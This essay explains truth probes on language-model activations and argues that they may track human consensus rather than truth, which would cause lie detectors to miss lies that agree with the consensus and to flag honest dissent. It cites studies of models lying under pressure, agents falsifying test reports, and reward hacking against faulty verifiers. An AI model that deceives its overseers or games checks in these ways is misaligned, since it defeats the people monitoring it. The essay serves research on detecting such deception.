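# What follows for AI lie detection if truth probes track human consensus

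## What is a truth probe, and what counts as an AI lie?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model, recorded as it processes a statement, to estimate whether the model treats the statement as true. Researchers build these probes largely because they hope to detect lies. A model lies when it asserts a claim while treating it as false, and this may be impossible to detect from the text of its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the method to scanning someone's brain while they contemplate a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether they believe it.

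### How a statement becomes a vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In a real model, each one has thousands of entries, and nobody knows in advance what any entry stands for.

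In these models, the vector for each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", an example from Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the vector for "The" contains nothing about the words that follow, while the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the end is the sensible place to look for the result. Most researchers therefore define h(s) as the activation at the last token of a statement s, in one chosen layer.

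Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it continue with TRUE or FALSE. Then they took activations from a second run on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", copied them into the Chicago run one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The answer moved when they copied the activations at the city's name, as expected, but also when they copied those at the end of the sentence, where the words are the same in both runs. The activations there carry information about the statement as a whole, and that information affects the answer.

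The choice of layer matters too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the distance between true and false statements with the scatter inside each group at every layer, and picked the layer with the highest ratio of distance to scatter. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 12, counting from zero. For the older Llama-2-7B, only one topic, Spanish vocabulary, produced a clear peak, so not every model has a readable separation between true and false.

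### Training a probe

A supervised probe learns from labels. Researchers collect statements whose truth they know, mark each one 1 for true or 0 for false, run them through the model and store h(s) for each. The language model itself does not change, and the probe never receives the words. A linear probe computes

p(s) = sigmoid(w·h(s) + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h(s), w·h(s) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The truth direction is the direction of w. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which adjusts them to minimize the average of −log(the probability the probe gives to the correct label).

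In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B on only 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The statements are deliberately mundane: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, which of two numbers is larger.

There is an even simpler recipe, which needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

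w = (mean true activation) − (mean false activation)

A toy model with two-dimensional activations makes the arithmetic visible. The coordinates are invented.

| Statement | Label | h(s) |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (3, 1) |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | true | (2, 3) |
| The city of Denver is in Vietnam. | false | (0, 1) |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | (1, −1) |

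The true mean is (2.5, 2) and the false mean is (0.5, 0), so w = (2, 2). Setting b = −5 puts the dividing line halfway between the two means, at (1.5, 1). (Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall average from the data beforehand, which has the same effect.) The Tokyo statement then gets 2·3 + 2·1 − 5 = 3, and sigmoid(3) is about 0.95. The Denver statement gets −3, and sigmoid(−3) is about 0.05. If the unlabeled statement "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" has activation (1, 1), its sum is −1 and its score is 0.27, so the probe classifies it as false, without much confidence.

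Logistic regression gives a different answer on the same four points. With centred data and no penalty, w settles in the direction (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), because the method maximises the gap between the groups and does not use their means. Both probes classify all four labelled statements correctly, but the difference-of-means probe would classify a new statement at (2.5, −0.5) as false, while the logistic probe would classify it as true. Four labels were not enough to determine the direction, and 1,600 labels in thousands of dimensions still leave many directions possible.

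Marks and Tegmark give a causal argument for the difference of means. They added each probe's w to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved, on a scale where 1 means the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one. For probes trained on statements about cities, the shift in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.77 with the difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the shifts were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively.

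### Truth, model belief, acceptance and assertion

Sturgeon and colleagues study false claims that were once widely believed, such as the claim that an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Suppose someone trained a language model only on text from before 1882, when physicists generally took the aether for granted, and then asked it whether the aether exists.

There is no aether, but the physicists of 1882 accepted that there was one. What the model represents as true is distinct from both the truth and what people accept. The model may have learned the physicists' view, or it may have inferred from the experiments in its training text that the aether isn't needed to explain the results. Its answer may also differ from what it represents as true.

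A lie is an assertion that contradicts what the model itself represents as true. A mistake is a representation that contradicts what is true. Acceptance appears in neither definition. With truth and acceptance fixed as above, four cases remain:

| The model represents the aether as | The model asserts that | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| real | the aether exists | sincere mistake |
| unreal | the aether exists | lie, in agreement with the consensus |
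| unreal | there is no aether | honest dissent |
| real | there is no aether | lie, although the assertion is true |

The last row looks odd, but philosophers have long discussed cases like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses the example of Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, whether or not it is.

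That traditional definition also requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement. Intentions are hard to establish in a language model, so Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave them out and target any statement that the model believes to be false. Their definition excludes misleading truths, and one has to judge separately whether a line of fiction or role-play counts as an assertion. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, instead dropped the belief requirement, because they thought it unclear what beliefs one could ascribe to the systems of the time. They defined an AI "lie" as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A truth probe is useful only against lies in the belief-based sense, because it estimates whether the model represents a statement as true, and one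 can compare that estimate with the model's answer.

According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a model that represents sentences as true must internally tag them as true or false and use the tags in working out what to output. The use matters because a probe could extract good predictions of truth from activations that the model itself uses in some other way. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a similar case, in which a forecaster has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster predicts the market well by reversing every tip, but these predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, even though they rest entirely on what he said.

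Researchers can also establish what a model believes without a probe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask the model about a fact three times with no pressure to lie, add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: a clear statement of the fact earlier in the conversation, the model's answer once the incentive to lie is gone, or training that the model could only have done well on by learning the fact. They also built a case in which a reader can't identify the lie from the text alone. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of them has the goal and is therefore lying.

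In practice, what a model says does seem to differ from what it represents. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, and the model adopted the identity in 98.4% of checks. Yet its probe scores for the false beliefs of the figure's era rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They conclude that this training changed what the model says with little effect on what it represents. That conclusion depends on the probe measuring truth as the model represents it, and they acknowledge that it may instead track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

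### Why look inside, and how to score a probe

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model, but it may not answer honestly. When Ren and colleagues pressured 30 early-2025 models to misstate facts, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Those models are now old, but the trend across sizes is harder to dismiss. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. Researchers also can't pay a model to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an economist can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

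In that study, people knew the right answers. Evans and colleagues expect AI claims to become harder to judge as systems improve, and compare a person judging a very capable AI to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. A working probe would be most valuable when neither the model's answer nor a human check is enough. Getting a model's output to reflect its internal knowledge in such cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

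Researchers test a probe on labelled statements that they kept out of its training data. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural-network probes on LLaMA 30b and tested each on a topic absent from its training data. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 for chemical elements to 0.97 for capital cities.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where one puts the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe gets four of six right, an accuracy of 0.67. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible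 pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 0.89. Bao and colleagues used AUROC to check that probes do not themselves create the separation between true and false statements. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 when they replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, and its positive cases are runs in which an agent falsified something. One probe separated these runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of them at a threshold where 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, and 18.9% at a threshold where 1% did.

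Both measures compare the probe with labels that people wrote, on statements about which people already agreed. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. If truth probes follow what people accept when that differs from the truth, which lies would they miss, and which honest statements would they flag? How could anyone test whether existing probes do this, or build ones that do not?

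## Why might a probe pick up what people accept instead of what is true?

A truth probe could end up tracking what people accept because of its labels or because of the language model it reads. People can only write reliable labels for statements they agree on, so the labels reflect the consensus of the labellers and the reference works they consult. The model learns to predict what people write, and distinguishing what is true from what most of them say may do little to improve its predictions. The probe could then pick up the consensus of whoever wrote the training text.

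### Labels come from statements people agree on

A supervised probe learns to predict labels, so it tracks truth only as far as the labels do. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this severely limits the training data, because people must be able to label each statement unambiguously and the model must have been able to learn whether it is true. This rules out claims about whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, whether Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition, and any scientific question still in dispute. For almost every remaining statement, what people accept matches what is true.

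On data like this, many other properties fit the labels as well as truth does. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, among them:

- true and commonly believed
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or believed by most Westerners
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by some particular person

A probe that tracks what people commonly believe could even fit the labels better than one that tracks truth. One dataset used in this research includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people learn at school, although humans also have a sense of balance. If someone labels that claim true, a probe that tracks common belief will score higher on it than one that tracks truth.

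There is evidence that probes pick up substitutes for truth when the data allow it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored 0.81 to 0.83 in accuracy on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), the same kind of probe scored between 0.37 and 0.41, which is worse than guessing. What these probes detected no longer matched the truth when the sentences contained "not".

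Adding negated sentences to the training data can help with that problem, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved accuracy on negated statements about other topics. It is much harder to stop a probe from tracking acceptance, because that would take statements that are true but rejected, or false but accepted, and labellers can only recognise those if they know better than the consensus. Abandoned beliefs such as the aether partly solve this, because people today can label the mistakes of 1880. Training without labels doesn't solve the problem by itself either, since Levinstein and Herrmann argue that "true and commonly believed" can pass the same tests of logical consistency as "true".

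Marks and Tegmark say their data cannot separate truth from common belief, verifiability, or belief among educated people. Even one of their harder test sets, a collection of general claims labelled by several people, has this limitation, because they kept only the claims on which no labeller disagreed.

"The Geometry of Truth" rules out a simpler explanation, that its probes track how likely a piece of text is. Given the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country to come next, although that makes the sentence false. Across the paper's negated statements about Spanish words, truth and the log probability of the text had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on negated datasets like these, while probes trained on true and false statements could classify them. But this control doesn't separate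 truth from acceptance, because adding "not" reverses both. People reject "Paris is not in France" as firmly as they accept "Paris is in France".

The label argument shows that the training data can't distinguish truth from acceptance, but not that a probe will track acceptance. A probe can only find a property that the model's activations contain. Suppose they contain both. Every true statement adds a vector u to the activation, and every accepted statement adds a vector v at right angles to u. In the training data, u and v always appear together or not at all, so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction w = u + v.

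Let u have length 1 and v have length 2. If a false, rejected statement scores 0, a true, accepted one scores 1² + 2² = 5, and the dividing line is at 2.5. The representation of a false but accepted statement contains only v, so it scores 4 and the probe classifies it as true. That of a true but rejected statement contains only u, so it scores 1 and the probe classifies it as false. If the lengths were swapped, the probe would classify both correctly. In this simplified picture, the probe follows whichever property the model represents more strongly, and that depends on how the model was trained.

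### How predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why a model trained to predict the next token would develop a truth direction. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most texts to go on to say that the earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

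To test whether falsehoods cluster, they used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had coded mentions of events for factuality. Among roughly 71,000 mentions with a definite code, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice that.

This support is weaker than it sounds, because the codes record whether an event happened according to the text, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. For example, "The two sides did not sign the treaty" contains a certain-false event, but the sentence may well be true. So mentions of things that didn't happen cluster in these articles, but those mentions need not be false claims. A test on an existing model bears more directly on the hypothesis. When Ravfogel and colleagues put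 two false sentences before a factual sentence, Llama 3 8B gave the correct final word about 4.5 times less probability than it did after true sentences.

They then built a miniature world in which the hypothesis holds by construction. Each training example has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". A fixed function g gives the correct attribute for each subject. For each example, the generator draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T = 1, both attributes are correct, and if T = 0, the generator draws both at random from the set A of all attributes.

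The interesting step is the prediction of y′. Take a model that has memorised g but makes no use of T. When A is large, the best it can do is give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, so it is:

- −log ρ, if T = 1
- −log((1 − ρ)/|A|) = −log(1 − ρ) + log|A|, if T = 0

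Weighting these by how often they occur gives an average loss of

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log|A|

A model that also knows T has no loss when T = 1, because it is certain of the answer. When T = 0 it can only guess, which costs log|A|. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log|A|. Subtract this from the line above, and the saving from knowing the hidden bit is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

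This is the binary entropy of ρ. (The result is exact in the limit as A grows.) With logarithms to base 2, the saving comes out in bits:

| Share of true examples, ρ | Saving on the fourth token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The model has to infer T, which it can do by comparing y with g(x). If they match, T is almost certainly 1.

Even a small saving was enough for a linear separation between true and false examples to emerge. At ρ = 0.99, with 512 subjects and a single layer, Ravfogel and colleagues' models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but only after around 7,500 could a linear probe suddenly separate true from false examples. The separation also appeared, more slowly, at ρ = 0.999, where the formula gives a saving of only about 0.01 bits. It did not appear in these fully trained models at ρ = 1, where there are no false examples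 and therefore no saving.

When a simplified version of the network combines x and y, it adds a vector for the answer it has stored for x and subtracts one for the answer it has just read. If the answers match, these vectors cancel and the total is shorter. The network then rescales the total to a fixed length, which makes matches and mismatches linearly separable and makes the model more confident in its stored answer for x′ after a match.

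### The same derivation with a false majority

The argument requires g to be a fixed function from subjects to attributes, but g doesn't have to be correct. Let m(x) be the answer that most of the training text gives for x, and suppose that it is false for some subjects. The generator now writes m(x) and m(x′) when T = 1, and random attributes when T = 0. A model that ignores T gives m(x′) a probability of about ρ, and one that uses T gives it a probability of 1 whenever T = 1. Both losses are the same as before, so using T still reduces the loss by H₂(ρ). The comparison inside the network doesn't change either, because the stored answer is now m(x).

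Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their setup means the attribute that is frequent in the training data for a given subject. If the model trained on text from before 1882 learned the hidden bit this way, it would sort statements as follows.

| Statement | True | Matches the majority answer | Inferred bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | yes | yes | 1 |
| The capital of France is Rome. | no | no | 0 |
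| Light waves travel through the aether. | no | yes | 1 |
| Light waves need no medium. | yes | no | 0 |

A probe trained on capital cities would find this direction and score perfectly on capital cities.

The miniature world differs from the real world in two relevant ways. Its dissenters answer at random, whereas real dissenters tend to repeat the same alternative. Its facts are also unconnected, so the model cannot detect that a majority answer is wrong. In arithmetic or physics, a false claim usually conflicts with other claims in the field.

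Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether such structure helps. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every error his generator could have made. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in an 86-million-parameter model. With four random errors for every correct solution, it got 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

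When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions lost their advantage. The model rated the correct solution as more likely in 48.8% of pairs, or 49.3% after adjusting for length, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed at about half. The model's preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it did so in 90%.

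These models were trained on synthetic maths, and Krestnikov measured their outputs, not their activations. He also could not explain why the correct solution still got 55.6% against a different single false rule. He had proposed that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, but he withdrew the claim after the two experiments meant to show this failed their controls. Still, a belief that most people share, like the aether, is usually a consistent story rather than a set of unrelated errors, so it resembles the condition in which truth had no advantage.

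### Why training might favour truth anyway

Levinstein and Herrmann, who compiled the list of rival properties, also argue that telling truth from falsehood could be a good way for a language model to predict the next token, even though truth is not part of the training objective. Some critics hold that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth because it only predicts which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs accurate beliefs about the companies she buys.

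In decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and it needs beliefs to work out what each act would lead to. Philosophers have long held that true beliefs generally help people succeed, and that evolution therefore favoured creatures that form them. On this view, anything under pressure to perform well across many tasks is also under some pressure to form true beliefs.

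The argument is strongest for text in which the world determines what comes next, such as the tables of measurements, program outputs, chess games and election results in training data. Getting the physics right helps a model predict the next reading from an experiment on the speed of light, whatever physicists believed at the time. A falsehood also causes more errors when more predictions depend on it. For example, a model with a wrong value for a physical constant will mispredict every calculation that uses it.

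Much of a language model's training text consists of people saying what they think. To predict how a physicist in 1880 finishes a sentence about light, a model needs to represent that he accepts the aether. Representing that he is wrong helps only to predict the data he reports. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that some situations put little pressure on a model to have accurate beliefs, and that in others inaccurate beliefs are an advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs at all is largely an empirical question.

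A capable model would therefore do best to represent both what is true and what people accept. Some evidence suggests that models can represent such properties separately. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe for the false beliefs of a past era was nearly at right angles to their truth probe. If models do represent both, the usefulness of truth is a reason to expect u in the model, but not to expect v to be small.

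### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

After modern models learn to predict text, they get further training, some of which depends much less on what people think. The clearest case of training that rewards truth over acceptance is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists possible checks: symbolic solvers for maths, tests for code, proof checkers for logic and wins or losses for games. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if every mathematician believes the theorem.

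The argument fails for the factual questions on the same list, which are checked against a database. People compiled the database, so training rewards the accepted answer. Training also usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can unlearn of what it learned from the text.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) offers evidence on whether this training changes what the model represents or only what it says. Bangera and Gupta tested OLMo-2-1B on school arithmetic at 13 checkpoints during the training. At each checkpoint, they planted errors in solutions the model had got right, for instance by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator, and trained probes to detect them. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes did not improve. For errors made by adding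 3, their AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the measurement error.

To check that their method could detect change, Bangera and Gupta trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance in the intermediate steps. Training seems to have changed how this model gives its final answer without much changing how well a probe can read its representation of errors.

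This is weak evidence against the idea that verifiable rewards sharpen a model's representation of truth. The model is tiny by current standards, and its behaviour changed by only 3.3 points. The first checkpoint was 200 steps into training, so an earlier change would not show. Nobody believes that the planted errors are correct, so an error detector that tracks truth would give the same results on them as one that tracks acceptance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the balance between truth and acceptance has shifted.

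A constant AUROC also doesn't mean that the direction stayed the same, because a newly fitted probe can detect a signal that has moved. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that in Nabi (2026), a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as before, but its direction had rotated. In *Honesty Is a Race*'s own experiments, a probe fixed before the training still detected its signal afterwards, even in models whose answers had collapsed into a single verdict. The rotation is evidently not always large enough to stop an old probe from working, but Bangera and Gupta's suggestion that probes from the original model should keep working throughout the training needs a direct test.

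These rewards are also limited because they favour whatever passes the check, which may not be correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model's reward from the checker rose while its answers became less accurate. If a program's tests are incomplete, the model can learn to write code that passes them but doesn't work. This isn't tracking what people accept in the ordinary sense, but it has a similar cause, because the model learns about a stand-in for the truth.

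### Where each pressure should win

A model should represent what is true over what people accept when it is often exposed to a claim's consequences and opinion can't change them. Most people say, when they first hear the Monty Hall puzzle, that switching doors makes no difference, but a short simulation shows that switching wins two times in three. A model rewarded for the results of running such programs has to represent the right answer, however many people believe the wrong one. Truth should also have an advantage, though a weaker one, when the errors in the training text all differ from one another, since Krestnikov's models favoured the correct answer in that case without being rewarded for it.

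A probe should pick up what people accept instead of what is true when everyone repeats the same mistake and little else depends on it. Suppose every encyclopedia credits an invention to the wrong person and the documents that would show this are lost. No measurement or test will contradict the encyclopedias, and storing the wrong name won't make a model worse at predicting text. Many claims about history, motives and reputations are like this.

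Scientific theories that are widely accepted but false are an intermediate case, and the hardest to predict. The aether fit much else that physicists believed, so text about it would look consistent. Experimental results counted against it, but they took up far less of the text than the theory. A weak model would probably store only the accepted view. A stronger one could benefit from working out what the results imply, but would still need the accepted view to predict what physicists write. A probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish words would then follow either the accepted view or what the results imply, depending on which the model represents more strongly. Its accuracy on the training topics would be the same in either case.

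## Which errors would a probe that tracks consensus make?

A probe that responds to consensus makes errors only where consensus and truth differ. Which errors it makes depends on how the property it reads combines the two. Medicine in 1980 provides an example, if consensus means the view of most doctors. They blamed peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine) on acid, stress and lifestyle, but a bacterium causes most of them. The table shows what four probes would output for four statements, assuming each probe reads its property perfectly.

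| Statement in 1980 | Truth | Acceptance | "True and accepted" | "True or accepted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stomach secretes acid. (true, accepted) | true | true | true | true |
| A bacterium causes most peptic ulcers. (true, not accepted) | true | false (wrong) | false (wrong) | true |
| Stress and way of life cause most peptic ulcers. (false, accepted) | false | true (wrong) | false | true (wrong) |
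| The stomach pumps blood. (false, not accepted) | false | false | false | false |

All four probes agree on the top and bottom rows, and ordinary test sets contain nothing else, because they are limited to settled claims.

In the middle rows, a probe that tracks "true and accepted" errs only on the truth that doctors did not accept, one that tracks "true or accepted" errs only on the falsehood that they did accept, and one that tracks acceptance alone errs on both. Levinstein and Herrmann include similar properties to all three in their list of what a probe might track instead of truth. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between widely held beliefs and objective truth, which would be "true and accepted".

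The four columns are the only rules that use just truth and acceptance and pass an ordinary test. Passing the test fixes the outputs in the top and bottom rows. Each of the other two rows can have either of two outputs, which makes four rules.

Moving a single probe's threshold can switch it between these rules. In the simplified picture where truth adds a vector of length 1 and acceptance adds one of length 2, the accepted truth scores 5, the unaccepted truth 1, the accepted falsehood 4 and the unaccepted falsehood 0. With a threshold of 2.5, both accepted statements pass, so the probe tracks acceptance. With a threshold between 4 and 5, only the accepted truth passes, so the probe tracks "true and accepted". With a threshold between 0 and 1, everything passes except the unaccepted falsehood, so the probe tracks "true or accepted". No threshold makes it track truth, because the accepted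 falsehood scores higher than the unaccepted truth.

### Claims that people have never judged

People who don't accept a claim may reject it, as doctors rejected the bacterial theory, or they may have no settled view. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example that nobody can judge: "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". There is also no consensus when experts are evenly split.

The table applies unchanged when people reject a claim. When they have no view, they accept neither the claim nor its denial. A probe that tracks only acceptance then labels both "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" false, although one of them must be true. A probe for "true and accepted" makes the same error. A probe for "true or accepted" labels both claims correctly, because neither is accepted and its output therefore depends only on truth.

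The two "false" outputs contradict each other, so the error can be detected without counting stars. But when people share a false belief, an acceptance probe's outputs would be consistent and wouldn't reveal the error. For example, the probe would mark the theory that stress causes ulcers as true and its denial as false.

A real probe returns a score, and the score depends on how the model represents the absence of a view. If a claim that nobody has judged simply lacks the acceptance vector, as a rejected claim does, it scores 1 when true and 0 when false. With the dividing line at 2.5, the probe calls both false. (Its AUROC on such claims would still be a perfect 1.0, because every truth scores above every falsehood.)

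But the model might instead add the acceptance vector for accepted claims and subtract it for rejected ones, and do the same with the truth vector for true and false claims. Accepted truths would then score 1 + 4 = 5 and rejected falsehoods −5, with the dividing line at 0. The other scores would be:

| Claim | People accept it | People reject it | No view exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | −3 (wrong) | 1 |
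| False | 3 (wrong) | −5 | −1 |

This probe misclassifies every claim that most people are wrong about. It correctly classifies claims that people have never considered, but only by a small margin. If its direction represented only whether people accept a claim, claims that people have no view on would score 0, and noise would determine the output.

The nearest evidence on real models is not encouraging. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some statements described invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained on true and false statements could abstain, since a claim counted as "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels fitted it. These probes still often confidently labelled the invented claims true or false. Probes trained with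 "neither" as a third class did much better overall.

However, a model has no information about Staakess. The result therefore doesn't settle what would happen if a model had worked out something that no person had considered, because its activations might contain a truth signal that a probe could read.

Many lies an AI agent could tell are about things the public has no view on. For example, nobody outside the conversation has an opinion on whether a particular agent ran the software tests it claims to have run. A probe that returns "false" for whatever people have not judged would flag the agent's report whether it was honest or a lie.

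### Why validation hides the fault

Suppose a researcher tests the four probes on 1,000 statements labeled by consensus, and 20 of the labels are wrong. Of these, 12 mark an accepted falsehood as true and 8 mark a rejected truth as false. A perfect truth probe would score 98% because it would disagree with all 20 wrong labels, while a perfect acceptance probe would score 100%.

| What the probe reads | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with the truth |
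|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 100% | 98.0% |
| "True or accepted" | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| "True and accepted" | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Truth | 98.0% | 100% |

Scoring against these labels ranks the acceptance probe above the truth probe, which is the wrong order. AUROC doesn't fix this, because it depends on the same labels. If half of the 1,000 labels are "true", the truth probe gets an AUROC of 0.98 and the acceptance probe gets 1.0. A researcher who looked up the 20 disagreements would find that the reference works match the acceptance probe's answer every time.

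Wrong labels have the same effect in training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a component trained on human labels to answer questions about what another model knows. They argue that if the people labelling ever make a mistake, training will favour a component that predicts what people would say, because its answers match the wrong labels. They still set labelling errors aside, because they see many plausible ways to keep such errors out of the training set and expect that a method that reliably found the truth with clean data would also work despite a few mistakes.

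A few wrong labels don't necessarily determine what a probe learns. For example, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights may not adjust to fit 20 wrong labels in 1,000. But the usual ways of cleaning data don't remove mistakes that everyone shares, because more labellers would give the same wrong labels.

If a researcher finds the 20 wrong labels and deletes those statements, the truth probe and the acceptance probe both score 100% on the remaining 980. The test no longer favours the acceptance probe, but to show that probe's errors, the researcher would have to keep the 20 statements and correct their labels.

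Real probes also make many ordinary errors, which can hide the difference. If a probe is around 90% accurate on 1,000 statements, chance alone can move its measured accuracy by almost two percentage points in either direction, about the size of the difference.

Another objection from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad is that human labels record knowledge that the model may lack. Anyone with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training does not represent the statement as true or false. A probe that learns to output "false" anyway may be capturing the labellers' choices rather than the model's knowledge. For lie detection, this is a fault even when the label is correct, because whether a model lies depends on what it represents as true.

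### Lies that conform and honest answers that don't

An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequences for lie detection. A model answers 900 yes-or-no questions and knows the right answer to all of them. The consensus is right on 850 questions and wrong on 50. The model tells 30 lies that contradict the consensus and 10 that agree with it. It also gives 40 honest answers that contradict the consensus. A detector raises an alarm whenever the model asserts something that an acceptance probe scores as false.

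| | Consensus is right (850) | Consensus is wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 820, no alarm | 40, alarm |
| Lies | 30, alarm | 10, no alarm |

The detector catches 30 of the 40 lies (75%). It raises 70 alarms, of which only 30 (43%) are correct. Yet it classifies 850 of the 900 answers correctly, an overall accuracy of 94%.

The detector's errors all fall on the 50 questions where the consensus is wrong. On those questions it misses every lie and flags every honest answer, for an AUROC of 0. It makes no errors on the 850 questions where the consensus is right, so a team that tested it only on questions with well-known answers would miss all of these errors.

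The other probes lead to different mistakes on the same 900 answers.

| What the probe reads | Lies caught, of 40 | Honest answers flagged, of 860 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Acceptance | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| "True and accepted" | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| "True or accepted" | 30 | 0 | 100% |

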